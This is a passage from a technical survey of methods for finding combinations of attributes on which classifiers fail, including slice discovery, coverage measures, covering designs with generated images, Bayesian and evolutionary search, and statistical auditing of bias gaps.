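They then looked for triples on which accuracy was at least 20 points below overall accuracy, using pictures of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They found 1,086 for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model that links images and text. Some of these are probably due to chance, like the false alarms on tiny slices described earlier. A classifier with 78 per cent accuracy and purely random errors would have about 250 such slices among 5,000 slices of ten images.

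The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86 per cent on average among four object detectors, but by only 31 per cent among the three bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detectors fail on inherently hard scenes, while the classifiers' failures are due more to their data. Their comparison applies the second-classifier check described earlier to thousands of slices at once.

To repair the ResNet-18, they added 500 images from the weakest slices to its training data, increasing it by a tenth. Accuracy rose from 78.0 to 83.9 per cent, which they report as a relative gain of 7.6 per cent. Adding 500 random images instead raised accuracy to 81.7 per cent, so almost four points of the gain came from having more data and about two from choosing images from the weak slices.

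### Relations and sentences

A list of tags can lose the relation between two objects. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" also fit a person half hidden behind a bicycle, which a detector may handle easily. Another of its examples is a dumpster that looks like a truck. The difficulty comes from the resemblance, which no tag on the dumpster records.

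A sentence can express such relations, and language models can write many such sentences. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) had already applied language models to classifiers. For each class, it averages the representations of the images that the classifier gets right and, separately, of those that it gets wrong. It subtracts the second average from the first, then retrieves the 100 or 200 captions or sentences from radiology reports that lie closest to the difference. For collapsed lungs, several of these mention chest tubes. Using only this text, a language model lists attributes on which the classifier may rely. LADDER then scores every image of the class for each attribute. If the images that lack an attribute have an error rate at least ten points above that of the class, LADDER reports them as a weak slice.

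On one collection of chest X-rays, the classifier recognised about 98 per cent of collapsed lungs with a chest tube but 31 per cent of those without. Ghosh and colleagues also made a set of drawings in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one. From the captions, the language model correctly guessed that the classifier relied on the boxes' relative positions. The tags "yellow box" and "red box" would not have included this information.

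LADDER only compares images within a class, so its weak slices pair a class with a missing attribute. To call the failure on collapsed lungs without tubes compositional, a tester must also check that the classifier does well on healthy lungs without tubes. Ghosh and colleagues name the method's need for good captions or reports as its main limitation. They partly avoided it by giving the language model other records. For breast cancer, this revealed a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and other patients.

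GH-ESD finds weaknesses in detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and in models that outline objects. A language model writes some hypotheses from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night", and others from captions of the data set. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps the hypothesis if, among objects scoring above 0.5, errors become more frequent as the score rises. It uses the steepest slope found in a sliding window, so a chance slope in a small window can let a false hypothesis through. A stricter version with a rank correlation and a significance test did about equally well.

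For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had three researchers write 42 descriptions of failures in detecting and outlining objects, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. For detection, GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched a described failure (precision). Together they matched 90% of the described failures (recall). HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations, with 36% precision and 71% recall.

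This comparison favours GH-ESD in two ways. The benchmark consists of failures that people had described in sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses, also judged each match. GH-ESD's lead was smaller on a measure that depends on the human annotation, the share of correct objects among the ten ranked highest in a slice (0.73 against 0.63).

The objection to tags is also limited, because tags can express a relation when the attribute list includes it. GH-ESD itself builds its hypotheses from an intermediate list of attributes and values, with entries like "occlusion: by person". Once "occluded by" is an attribute with "person" as one of its values, the relation is a cell in the grid like any other. HiBug2 misses the failure because neither a person nor a language model put that attribute on the list.

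For ordinary classifiers, the ranking of the methods is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues found LADDER better than Domino on every data set they tried. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Domino scored 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA, while LADDER scored 0.86 and 0.85. This reversal suggests that how each team ran the methods matters as much as the methods themselves. Waterbirds may also be too easy to distinguish the methods, since three of the older ones already had a perfect score.

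### Asking a person which errors belong together

These methods use a model to group inputs that share an attribute. A person could often group them better but can't read thousands of inputs. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested how few human judgements would be enough.

The data were online comments for training toxicity classifiers. People had already defined slices of the data, such as comments that mention women or Christians, or comments that drew a "disagree" reaction. The procedure starts with a few comments known to be in or out of a slice. It fits a small membership classifier to them, using the numbers that the language model Llama 3.1 computes internally for each comment. The annotator then labels the comment on which the membership classifier is least certain, and the procedure adds that label and fits the classifier again.

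For the "disagree" slice, the best version reached 85.8 per cent accuracy after 250 labels from a pool of 12,504 comments, while simpler versions needed 1,000 to 3,500 labels to reach 81 to 83 per cent. Requesting labels for uncertain comments worked better than requesting them for random comments or a deliberately varied selection. Slices with telltale words, such as those about women or Christians, were easier than slices that depend on how readers felt.

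These percentages measure how well the procedure recognises membership of a slice. They don't show whether a toxicity classifier does worse on it, which has to be measured separately. They are also hard to judge without knowing the size of the slice, because if a slice holds a fifth of all comments, a rule that puts no comment in it is right 80 per cent of the time. Errors accumulate when slices are combined. If two membership classifiers are each right 85.8 per cent of the time and err independently, both are right on only 74 per cent of comments.

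### Why no search can promise to check everything

HiBug2 stops at three or four attributes because searching larger combinations takes too much computation. Kearns and colleagues proved that this difficulty is not limited to one algorithm. They studied auditing, which means searching all subgroups of a given kind for one where a classifier's rate of positive answers (or of false positives) is far from the overall rate, with more weight given to large groups.

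They showed that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a problem researchers already knew to be hard. Agnostic learning means finding a good rule of a given kind when no rule of that kind fits the data perfectly. In the weak version, if some rule of that kind predicts clearly better than chance, the algorithm only has to find one that beats chance by some margin.

An algorithm that solves one of the two problems can also solve the other. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" for 50 out of 100 people, including nine of the ten people in some subgroup. The rule "positive inside the subgroup, negative outside" predicts nine of the ten answers inside correctly. Of the 90 people outside, 41 get a positive answer, so the rule is right about the other 49. In total it is right about 58 out of 100, which is better than a coin toss. Conversely, any rule that predicts the answers well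 enough picks out a group with an unusual rate of positive answers, either the people who fit the rule or those who don't.

Kearns and colleagues proved that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, there are data on which no algorithm can always complete the audit in polynomial time when subgroups are defined by yes/no attributes joined with "and". Their proof covers decisions and false positives, but the same argument should apply to errors in general if "wrong" replaces "positive".

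The difficulty is computing which subgroup to look at, and more data would not remove it. The number of examples needed to measure all the subgroups grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. But 30 yes/no attributes allow about 206 trillion subgroup descriptions, because a description can require, exclude or ignore each attribute.

The hardness result applies only when the length of combinations is unlimited. The same 30 attributes give 1,740 pairs and 32,480 triples, and a computer can check all of them quickly. A tester willing to assume that failures involve at most three attributes can search all such combinations in the data, as HiBug2 nearly does.

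Auditing a classifier for weak groups is hard in the worst case, but Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary learning methods often do well on such problems, and that whatever works for learning on a given data set also works for auditing it. A tester can therefore train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the attributes. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression as the auditor in an experiment on crime data with 18 protected attributes. If the second model beats chance, it has found a weak group. If it doesn't, there may be no such group, or the second model may have missed it.

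*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, a follow-up paper from 2024, proves that it is hard even to establish that a harmed subgroup exists, without identifying it. The paper also gives a guarantee that if the data pass certain tests for being well behaved and the audit finds no harmed group, the classifier is fair to all groups of the kind examined.

### Counting what is absent

A slice discovery method can only return slices that have members. To find the gaps, a tester can borrow a measure from software testing, where studies have found that interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all failures. The measure is t-way coverage, the share of all valid combinations of t attribute values that a data set contains:

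coverage = (number of different t-value combinations in the data) ÷ (number of valid t-value combinations)

Take a small grid with two digits (3 and 7), two colours (blue and cyan) and two backgrounds (white and navy). It has eight cells. There are three ways to choose two of the attributes, and four pairs of values for each choice, which makes 12 pairs. Suppose the training set contains four kinds of image: blue 3s on white, cyan 3s on white, blue 7s on white and blue 7s on navy. All six single values occur, so 1-way coverage is 100 per cent. Nine of the 12 pairs occur, so 2-way coverage is 75 per cent. Four of the eight triples occur, so 3-way coverage is 50 per cent. The missing pairs are cyan 7, 3 on navy, and cyan on navy. (Four well-chosen kinds of image could have covered all 12.)

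Coverage refers to every valid combination, including many that a classifier will never meet. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure that compares two data sets with each other, called set-difference coverage:

difference(A, B) = (number of combinations in A but not in B) ÷ (number of combinations in A)

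Suppose the test set for the small grid contains cyan 7s on white and blue 7s on white. It has five pairs: cyan 7, blue 7, 7 on white, cyan on white, and blue on white. Only the cyan 7 is missing from training, so difference(test, training), the share of test pairs that are new to the classifier, is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Five of the nine training pairs are missing from the test set, so difference(training, test), the share of training pairs that go untested, is 5/9, or 56 per cent.

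Both formulas count a combination once, whether the data contain one image of it or a thousand, and depend entirely on which attributes have been recorded.

### Does coverage predict errors?

Cody and colleagues trained a small network on 9,000 upright MNIST digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 for each angle. They described every image by four attributes: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is (in four bands), and its region. To define the regions, they trained another network to compress upright digits into a few numbers, reduced these to a point on a square, and divided the square into 25 regions. With four attributes, each image contains six pairs of values.

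| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy on images with familiar pairs only | Accuracy on images with an unfamiliar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

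The last two columns are the best evidence for coverage. At every angle, the network did 12 to 31 points worse on images with at least one pair absent from training. At 15 degrees, only 161 of the 10,000 images had such a pair, so a tester could pick out a small, hard test set before running the classifier.

The share of test pairs missing from training, which a developer would naturally check, hardly predicts accuracy. It stays between 5 and 10 per cent while accuracy falls from 95 to 17 per cent. Cody and colleagues base their claim of a correlation on the reverse difference, the share of training pairs missing from the test set, which does follow accuracy. But the reverse difference can be high for harmless reasons. In the small grid, a test set containing only blue 7s on white lacks six of the nine training pairs, yet the classifier has seen every pair in those images during training.

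The experiment is also weaker evidence about combinations than it appears from the table. Digits turned by 90 degrees have an angle that never occurred in training, and angle is not one of the four recorded attributes. As a result, most errors at 90 degrees (about 5,400) are on images that count as covered, compared with 2,900 on images with an unfamiliar pair. When Cody and colleagues left out the region, the only attribute that changes much with rotation, the correlation with error disappeared. They report no control trained on the missing pairs, so some of the images with unfamiliar pairs may be harder to read for other reasons.

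Adding the missing pairs to the training data did not reliably help either. One network was trained on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees and another on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and both were tested at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The share of test pairs missing from training was almost the same, at 7.8 and 7.0 per cent, but 1,337 test images contained such a pair for the first network and only 232 for the second. The second was more accurate on familiar pairs, at 85 per cent against 75, but it had also trained on more images and had seen digits at 30 degrees. When the network trained on upright digits was fine-tuned on rotated ones, it learned more slowly with images of unfamiliar pairs mixed in than with random images alone. Adding images from the same regions as those pairs did help, whether or not the images contained the pairs.

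The main published criticism is older and concerns a different kind of coverage, the number of activity patterns that a test set triggers in a network's internal units. Cody and colleagues quote a 2019 paper in which Li and colleagues argued that nearly all possible patterns belong to adversarial inputs rather than natural ones. They also found no correlation between this coverage and the number of errors on natural inputs.

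Set-difference coverage avoids the first problem because it only counts combinations that occur in real data, so it can't list a combination that is missing from both data sets. On the second point, Cody and colleagues say that their results falsify the criticism, since recorded attributes are like the first layer of a network. This overstates their results, because a correlation for four attributes of the input doesn't show whether coverage of a network's internal units predicts anything.

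### The two methods on one grid

The small grid shows which method can answer for which pair. The training set holds nine pairs and the test set five.

| | In the test set | Not in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | blue 7, 7 on white, blue on white, cyan on white: slice discovery can measure accuracy | blue 3, cyan 3, 3 on white, 7 on navy, blue on navy: familiar to the classifier but untested |
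| Not in the training set | cyan 7: set-difference coverage flags it, and slice discovery can measure accuracy | 3 on navy, cyan on navy: only t-way coverage lists them, and nothing measures accuracy |

With a random split, the lower left cell is nearly empty because the test set has the same gaps as the training set. Almost all the pairs that could produce compositional failures by omission are therefore in the lower right, where slice discovery has no examples to analyze. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for GH-ESD, which had to drop the hypothesis about cars behind trees because too few images showed such cars.

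Coverage has the opposite weakness. It lists both 3s on navy and cyan digits on navy as absent, but doesn't show which is more likely to cause errors. A classifier may handle most absent pairs correctly, as the earlier results on the ten-by-ten grid showed.

Chen and colleagues used two methods to guess which combinations a classifier would fail on. The first takes a slice on which the classifier fails and swaps one of its values for the most similar value of the same attribute, so a failure on cyan 7s would suggest checking turquoise 7s. The second asks GPT for combinations that are likely to confuse any classifier. On the suggested slices, the ResNet-18's performance was 7.6 per cent below its overall level with the first method and 18.4 per cent below it with the second. For object detection, the drops were 64.6 per cent with the first method and 18.0 per cent with the second. The guesses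 were better than chance, but checking them required images of each suggested slice, and if no collection contains a combination, someone has to make those images.

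## Choosing which combinations to generate and test

A program that tints digits, or an image generator that works from a written description, can produce images of any combination a tester wants, so gaps in an existing dataset no longer limit what the tester can check. But generating and testing each combination takes time, and a tester who doesn't have time to test them all has to decide which to try next. How much time a good choice saves depends on how the failing combinations are distributed across the grid of possible combinations.

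### Ten failing cells in a hundred

Suppose a classifier fails on ten of the 100 cells of the coloured-digit grid, and 20 images are enough to determine whether a cell fails. The simplest plan is to test the cells in random order without repeats. The ten failing cells split the other 90 into 11 runs: one before the first failure, nine between failures and one after the last. Because the order is random, each run has the same average length, about 8.2 cells. On average, the tester finds the first failure after about nine tests and the last after about 92. With a budget of 20 cells, the chance of finding at least one failure is 90 per cent, but the tester will find only two of the ten on average.

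Now suppose the ten failures fill one row or column of the grid, such as all the cyan digits or all the 7s, and the tester expects this. The tester still needs about nine random tests to find the first failure. If it is a cyan 7, either the colour or the digit could be at fault, so the tester tries another cyan digit. If that fails too, the tester finishes the cyan row, and if it passes, the tester turns to the other 7s. The remaining nine failures take nine tests, plus one more if the first guess was wrong, which happens about half the time, so the tester finds all ten in about 19 tests.

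The tester can save a few more tests by starting with a blue 0, an orange 1, a green 2 and so on, using each digit and each colour once. One of these ten tests must hit the failing row or column. This takes 5.5 tests on average and reduces the total to about 15.

If the ten failures are scattered at random, using earlier results to choose the next combination doesn't help. Suppose a tester has tried 20 of 100 combinations and found three failures. Seven failures remain among the other 80, and each of the 80 has the same 7 in 80 chance of being one of them. The same reasoning applies at every step, so no order of testing finds failures faster on average than any other.

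The argument depends on every arrangement of ten failing cells being equally likely. If whole rows fail more often than scattered cells, for example, a failure on a cyan 7 makes failures on the other cyan digits more likely, and a good rule for choosing tests can use this. Every method below that learns from earlier tests relies on an assumption about which arrangements are more likely, and it saves tests only to the extent that the assumption holds.

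### Covering every pair

The blue 0, orange 1 and so on form a small covering design, a set of tests that includes every value, or every combination of a chosen number of values, at least once. Covering designs come from software testing, as does the coverage measure for existing data. The tester writes the full list of tests before running any of them.

Suppose images of cars cover three times of day, four viewpoints, six kinds of weather, four backgrounds and five colours. These attributes give 3 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 cells, the same number Martin and colleagues had for their aircraft detector. Pairs of values from two attributes, such as an orange car in snow, total 191 across the ten ways to choose two attributes.

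Each test has one value for every attribute, so it covers ten pairs of values at once. Weather and colour alone make 30 pairs, and each test covers only one of those, so covering every pair takes at least 30 tests. Thirty tests, or 2 per cent of the grid, are enough if the tester uses each pairing of weather and colour once and varies the other three attributes suitably. Covering larger combinations takes many more tests.

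| Values that must occur together | Combinations of that size | Fewest tests possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 6 |
| 2 | 191 | 30 |
| 3 | 818 | at least 120 |
| 4 | 1,728 | at least 480 |
| 5 | 1,440 | 1,440 |

A design that covers every pair of values can miss any failure that needs three. Suppose the classifier fails only on orange cars in snow seen from behind. The 30 tests include an orange car in snow, an orange car from behind and a car from behind in snow, but these may be three different images, all of which the classifier gets right. Colour, weather and viewpoint make 120 triples, and 30 tests can cover at most 30 of them, so the design misses at least three-quarters of the possible failures of this kind.

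The advantage over random testing is also modest at this size, since thirty random cells contain just under four-fifths of the 191 pairs on average. The design guarantees that no pair is missing, which matters most to someone who has to vouch for the classifier.

When a test in the design fails, the tester still has to find out which values are responsible, because each test combines five attributes and so contains ten pairs of values. Changing one attribute at a time takes five more tests. If the failure disappears when the tester changes either the weather or the colour, and persists when the tester changes any of the other three attributes, the pair of weather and colour caused the failure. This works if the replacement values don't cause failures themselves and the original test has only one cause of failure.

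### Covering designs with generated images

Metzen and colleagues combined a covering design with a text-to-image generator in a method called PromptAttack. They described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Covering every triple of attribute values took 1,230 of them. For each one they filled in a sentence template, had Stable Diffusion draw 16 images, and ran five ImageNet classifiers on the results. They scored each combination by the median probability that a classifier gave to a class, so that a few badly drawn images would not decide the score.

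The total was 19,680 images, compared with about 300,000 for the full grid. The same images could be used to test all five classifiers and to search for each kind of wrong answer, such as "pickup" or "police van". Metzen and colleagues chose 16 images per combination after a trial in which they built classifiers of cars and trucks that were weak on one known combination out of 100, and checked how high the method ranked it. Using more than 16 images per combination barely improved the ranking.

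Naming the combination in the description makes the generator produce rare combinations much more often. The generator was given the description "An image of a car" 40,000 times and almost never produced some of the 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. The rarest made up less than one image in 10,000. When the descriptions named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least one image in 200, which is half of an equal share.

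The search produced the orange minivan in a snowy forest that some classifiers misclassify as a snowplow. Metzen and colleagues then started from a plain rear view of a minivan, changed one attribute at a time, and recorded the predictions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

| Description (all rear views of a minivan) | "Minivan" | "Snowplow" |
|---|---|---|
| No other attribute | 100% | 0% |
| Small | 100% | 0% |
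| Orange | 100% | 0% |
| Snowy | 97% | 3% |
| In a forest | 100% | 0% |
| Small, orange, snowy and in a forest | 70% | 30% |

Adding up the separate losses predicts 97 per cent for the last row, so this is a clear compositional failure, and testing single changes would not have revealed it. In an analysis of variance over the tested cells, at least three attributes together were needed to explain most of the variation in "snowplow" answers. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans are and more often stand in front of snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plow. This is plausible, but they did not check it against the training data.

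They also looked for real photographs that matched the description and kept 16. Each classifier they tried misclassified six to eight of these as snowplows. Even ConvNeXt-B, which made this mistake on only 1 per cent of the generated images, made it on six of the photographs. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they make it unlikely that the failure occurs only on generated images.

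A second search, over descriptions of people, found a potentially harmful failure. When Metzen and colleagues limited the labels to "human" and "ape", one network labelled a quarter of the generated images of older African men with long hair "ape". A larger version did so for 3 per cent.

The orange minivan combination specifies all five attributes, and a design that covers every triple of values is not guaranteed to include any particular combination of five. Any one full combination had about a 7 per cent chance of being among the 1,230 tested. The search may have found this one partly by luck, and the classifier may do worse on some of the 17,490 combinations that remain untested.

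A search that learns from its results might have found them. On the same minivans, an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the worst cells so far, found a slightly more severe failure for the answer "pickup". It did less well on other wrong answers because it looks for only one per run. A fixed design makes more sense when the same images will be used for many questions, and a guided search makes more sense when there is one question and each image takes a lot of resources to produce.

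### Using past results to choose the next test

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the highest or lowest value of something that is expensive to measure. Here the quantity is a classifier's accuracy on a cell, and the tester looks for the lowest. The method runs in a loop:

1. Test a few cells at random.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far. For every untested cell, it predicts the accuracy and gives a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
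3. Score every untested cell with a rule that uses both numbers, and test the cell with the best score.
4. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the classifier's accuracy on a cell from its results on similar cells. The prediction is more uncertain for cells that resemble few or none of those already tested.

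A common rule for step 3 is expected improvement, the average amount by which a test will beat the best result so far. Let b be the lowest accuracy found so far, and let m and s be the predicted accuracy of an untested cell and the standard deviation of that prediction. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, then

expected improvement = (b − m) Φ(z) + s φ(z), where z = (b − m) / s

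Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Suppose the lowest accuracy so far is 60 per cent. The surrogate predicts 62 per cent for cyan 1s, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 75 per cent for brown 4s, with a standard deviation of 15. Both cells have a 16 per cent chance of falling below 60, but brown 4s could fall much further below it. The expected improvement is 0.17 points for cyan 1s and 1.25 points for brown 4s, so the rule picks brown 4s, although their predicted accuracy is higher. Without the uncertainty term, the tester would keep testing cells similar to the first failure and might never test others.

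In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) applied this loop to a classifier that decides whether an image contains a dog. The classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They described dogs by weather, location, time of day, colour (including green and blue) and viewpoint. After they removed impossible cases, such as sun at night, 1,032 combinations remained.

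To compare search rules fairly, they first tested every cell, with 50 usable images for each. A second model, CLIP, discarded images that did not match their description, so the generator sometimes had to generate hundreds of images to yield 50. The grid took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes a cell. They could then simulate any search rule by looking up the stored accuracies, and averaged the results over ten runs.

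The Bayesian search started with ten random cells. Le Coz and colleagues measured how many cells it had to test to find the 103 with the lowest accuracy, a tenth of the grid. Their paper gives the figure as about 40 per cent of all cells in one place and about 300 cells, or 29 per cent, in another. This cuts image generation from 200 hours to between 60 and 83, and the number of usable images from 51,600 to between about 15,000 and 21,000. A random search has to test nearly the whole grid to find all 103. A genetic algorithm, which generates new cells from the worst ones found so far, came second to the Bayesian search.

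This result is limited evidence about compositional failures because the surrogate was a Lasso, a linear regression that sets weak effects to zero. Its input was a list of yes/no entries, one for each attribute value, so it predicts accuracy by adding one number for the colour, one for the location and so on. The tester uses the same additive prediction to decide whether a failure belongs to a combination. In the two-by-two table of blue and cyan digits, where every digit and every colour averages 80 per cent, a Lasso would predict 80 per cent for all four cells, although two are at 60 per cent and two are at 100.

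The search therefore worked because the dog classifier's weak cells were mostly explained by individual attribute values on which it did poorly. Le Coz and colleagues also tried random forests, which can represent interactions between attributes, and these ranked the cells about equally well, so interactions probably mattered little on this grid. For a classifier that fails only on cyan 7s, the same surrogate would not reduce the number of combinations to test.

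A Lasso also gives no standard deviation, and Le Coz and colleagues describe no other estimate of uncertainty. They call their selection rule "inspired by" expected improvement, but with a single prediction per cell it seems to amount to testing the cell with the lowest predicted accuracy. They acknowledge that such a search can miss a cell that is difficult for a different reason from the rest. In a real search, the tester also has no stored table for checking whether any weak cells remain.

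They found covering designs little better than random selection, a criticism of Metzen and colleagues' approach. The result is partly due to the measure used. A covering design spreads its tests evenly over the attribute values, so the average accuracy of its cells should be close to that of the whole grid, as with a random sample.

Le Coz and colleagues say that their design for triples has 61 cells, but eight colours, seven locations and the kinds of weather make about 200 possible triples, and each needs its own test. Sixty-one is about right for a design that covers pairs, since colour and location make 56 pairs. Their closest comparison therefore probably shows that a pairwise design finds few of the weakest cells, and it remains unclear how a true design for triples would do.

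*Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related tree search that adds attributes to a description one at a time and skips every extension of a description that already fails. It tests image generators, not classifiers.

### Corruptions that occur together

Attributes can also describe how an image is corrupted. A photograph may be noisy, blurred and too bright at once, but benchmarks usually apply one corruption at a time. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) used four corruptions (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation), each at six levels from none to severe, which gives 1,296 combinations. They applied each combination to the same 10,000 photographs, so a full test needs about 13 million classifications.

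The most severe mixes destroy the image, so any classifier will fail on them, and searching only for the largest loss of accuracy is pointless. Arif and colleagues therefore score each mix on both the accuracy lost and fidelity, the similarity between the corrupted images and the originals. Suppose mix A lowers accuracy by 30 points at a fidelity of 0.9, mix B by 50 points at 0.6, and mix C by 25 points at 0.8. A beats C on both scores, so C can be ignored. B lowers accuracy more than A but has lower fidelity, so neither beats the other on both scores. The mixes that no other mix beats on both scores form the Pareto front, and the search tries to find all of them.

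The search uses the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II. It tests 110 random mixes, then creates new ones by combining the levels of two existing mixes and changing some at random. It ranks old and new mixes together by how many layers of better mixes lie above them, and keeps the best 110. Among equally ranked mixes, it keeps those with few neighbours in damage and fidelity, so that the remaining mixes spread along the whole front.

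On the photographs, the front held 27 of the 1,296 mixes. With one measure of fidelity, nine of the 27 used a single corruption and 18 used two or more. With another measure, only four used a single corruption. Testing one corruption at a time would therefore have missed most of the mixes that seriously reduce accuracy while leaving the picture recognisable. A mix on the front is not necessarily a compositional failure. Blur and noise may each lower accuracy by ten points and together lower it by 20, and Arif and colleagues do not compare the loss from a mix with the sum of the losses from its individual corruptions.

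They ran the same search on a model that detects paraphrased questions, using typos and other small edits, and on a model that writes code from instructions. The table shows the average share of the front that each method had found over the whole run, so methods that found it earlier score higher. Random testing scores about 0.5.

| Task | Fidelity measure | Pareto search | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Random |
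|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | SSIM | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Photographs | KID | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Question pairs | chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Question pairs | BERT-F1 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| Code (HumanEval) | chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| Code (HumanEval) | BERT-F1 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Code (MBPP) | chrF | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
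| Code (MBPP) | BERT-F1 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

The greedy search and the genetic algorithm use the lower of the two scores as a single score. The Pareto search clearly wins on photographs, but on text and code it comes first in only one row out of six. Arif and colleagues conclude that the Pareto search helps when the front is broad. The comparison may also favor it, because they chose its settings from 64 candidates by how well it recovered the front on these same tasks, then used those settings for the genetic algorithm too.

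Even where the Pareto search works, it reduces testing only moderately. It had to test between 36 and 89 per cent of the combinations, depending on the task, to find the whole front. The front contains at most a few dozen combinations, but the search finds the last of them slowly.

Searching for damage alone scored between 0.19 and 0.38, well below random testing, because it quickly led to ruined inputs. Searching for fidelity alone did surprisingly well, scoring between 0.61 and 0.77. Its top score was higher than any from the Pareto search, so on at least one task it was better to ignore the model's errors. This casts doubt on the claim by Arif and colleagues that both objectives are necessary. Most mixes on the Pareto front may be mild ones, which a search for fidelity finds early.

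### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

A tester may want to find as many failing cells as possible, for example to collect training images for them. A regulator may want to know what share of cells fails, or how much worse a classifier does for one group than for another. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) treats these as separate problems and derives the best rule for each. In active search, the value of a set of tests is the number of targets found. In active surveying, tests are more valuable the more they reduce the variance of the estimated total number of targets.

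The two rules can choose different cells even when only one test remains. Suppose cyan 7s have a 90 per cent chance of failing, and their result says nothing about other cells. Brown 4s have a 50 per cent chance of failing, and eight other brown digits will have the same result as them. To find one more failure, the tester should choose cyan 7s. To estimate how many cells fail, the tester should choose brown 4s, because that test shows whether nine cells fail, while testing cyan 7s covers only one cell that was already likely to fail.

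When more than one test remains, testing the cell most likely to fail each time may not find the most failures. Garnett and colleagues illustrate this with three items, which can be restated in terms of the grid. Suppose the tester has two tests. Cyan 1s and cyan 7s either both fail or both pass, with a 25 per cent chance of failing, and gray 5s have an independent 30 per cent chance of failing. Testing gray 5s and then a cyan cell finds 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 failures on average. If the tester starts with cyan 7s instead, a failure means that cyan 1s are certain to fail too, so the tester tests them next. If cyan 7s pass, the tester turns to gray 5s. This strategy finds 2 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.725 failures on average.

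Garnett and colleagues proved that a rule that plans further ahead can beat one that plans fewer steps by any factor, if the targets come in large enough clusters. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. For 1,000 cells and three steps, a direct calculation takes on the order of eight billion operations, though Garnett and colleagues found ways to skip many of them. If the cells are independent, planning ahead brings no benefit.

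Results from a search for failures give a poor estimate of the overall failure rate. The tester who followed the failing row ran about 19 tests and found ten failures, a rate of 53 per cent, when the true rate over the grid was 10 per cent. A random sample of 20 cells would contain only two failures on average, but its estimate of the rate would be unbiased, with a standard error of about six percentage points.

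Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, make a similar distinction for language models. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, can show that a failure exists but does not estimate how common it is. An audit, in their sense, estimates a defined quantity, which in their paper is the difference in how well a model ranks texts about two groups of people. For a model that scores comments for toxicity, they calculate the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, separately for comments about each group, and subtract one result from the other.

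Their method trains two surrogate models that must both roughly reproduce the scores the audited model has already given. One is trained to show the largest gap consistent with those scores and the other the smallest, so the true gap should lie between the two. The method next queries the audited model on the comments where the surrogates' scores differ most, since those answers rule out the most possibilities. The audit stops when the interval between the two gaps is narrow enough.

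Hartmann and colleagues used about 50,000 online comments to audit a model that they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. Their method needed 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. That ratio is uncertain because the range for random sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. With a looser target of 0.05, their method needed 80 queries and random sampling needed 452.

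They also audited GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, on guessing people's occupations from short biographies. The gap in this task was not planted, and it was between 0.02 and 0.045. The method needed 340 queries to reach an error of 0.02, against 1,748 for balanced sampling. To reach an error of 0.05 it needed 148 against 212, but that error is larger than the gap, so the estimate could not have shown whether a gap existed.

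The queries that narrow such an interval are not the ones most likely to expose errors, and the method does not group the errors it finds into weak combinations. A tester who needs both a list of failing cells and a failure rate can set aside part of the budget for a random sample of cells and calculate the rate from that sample alone.

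## Language-model agents that choose the tests

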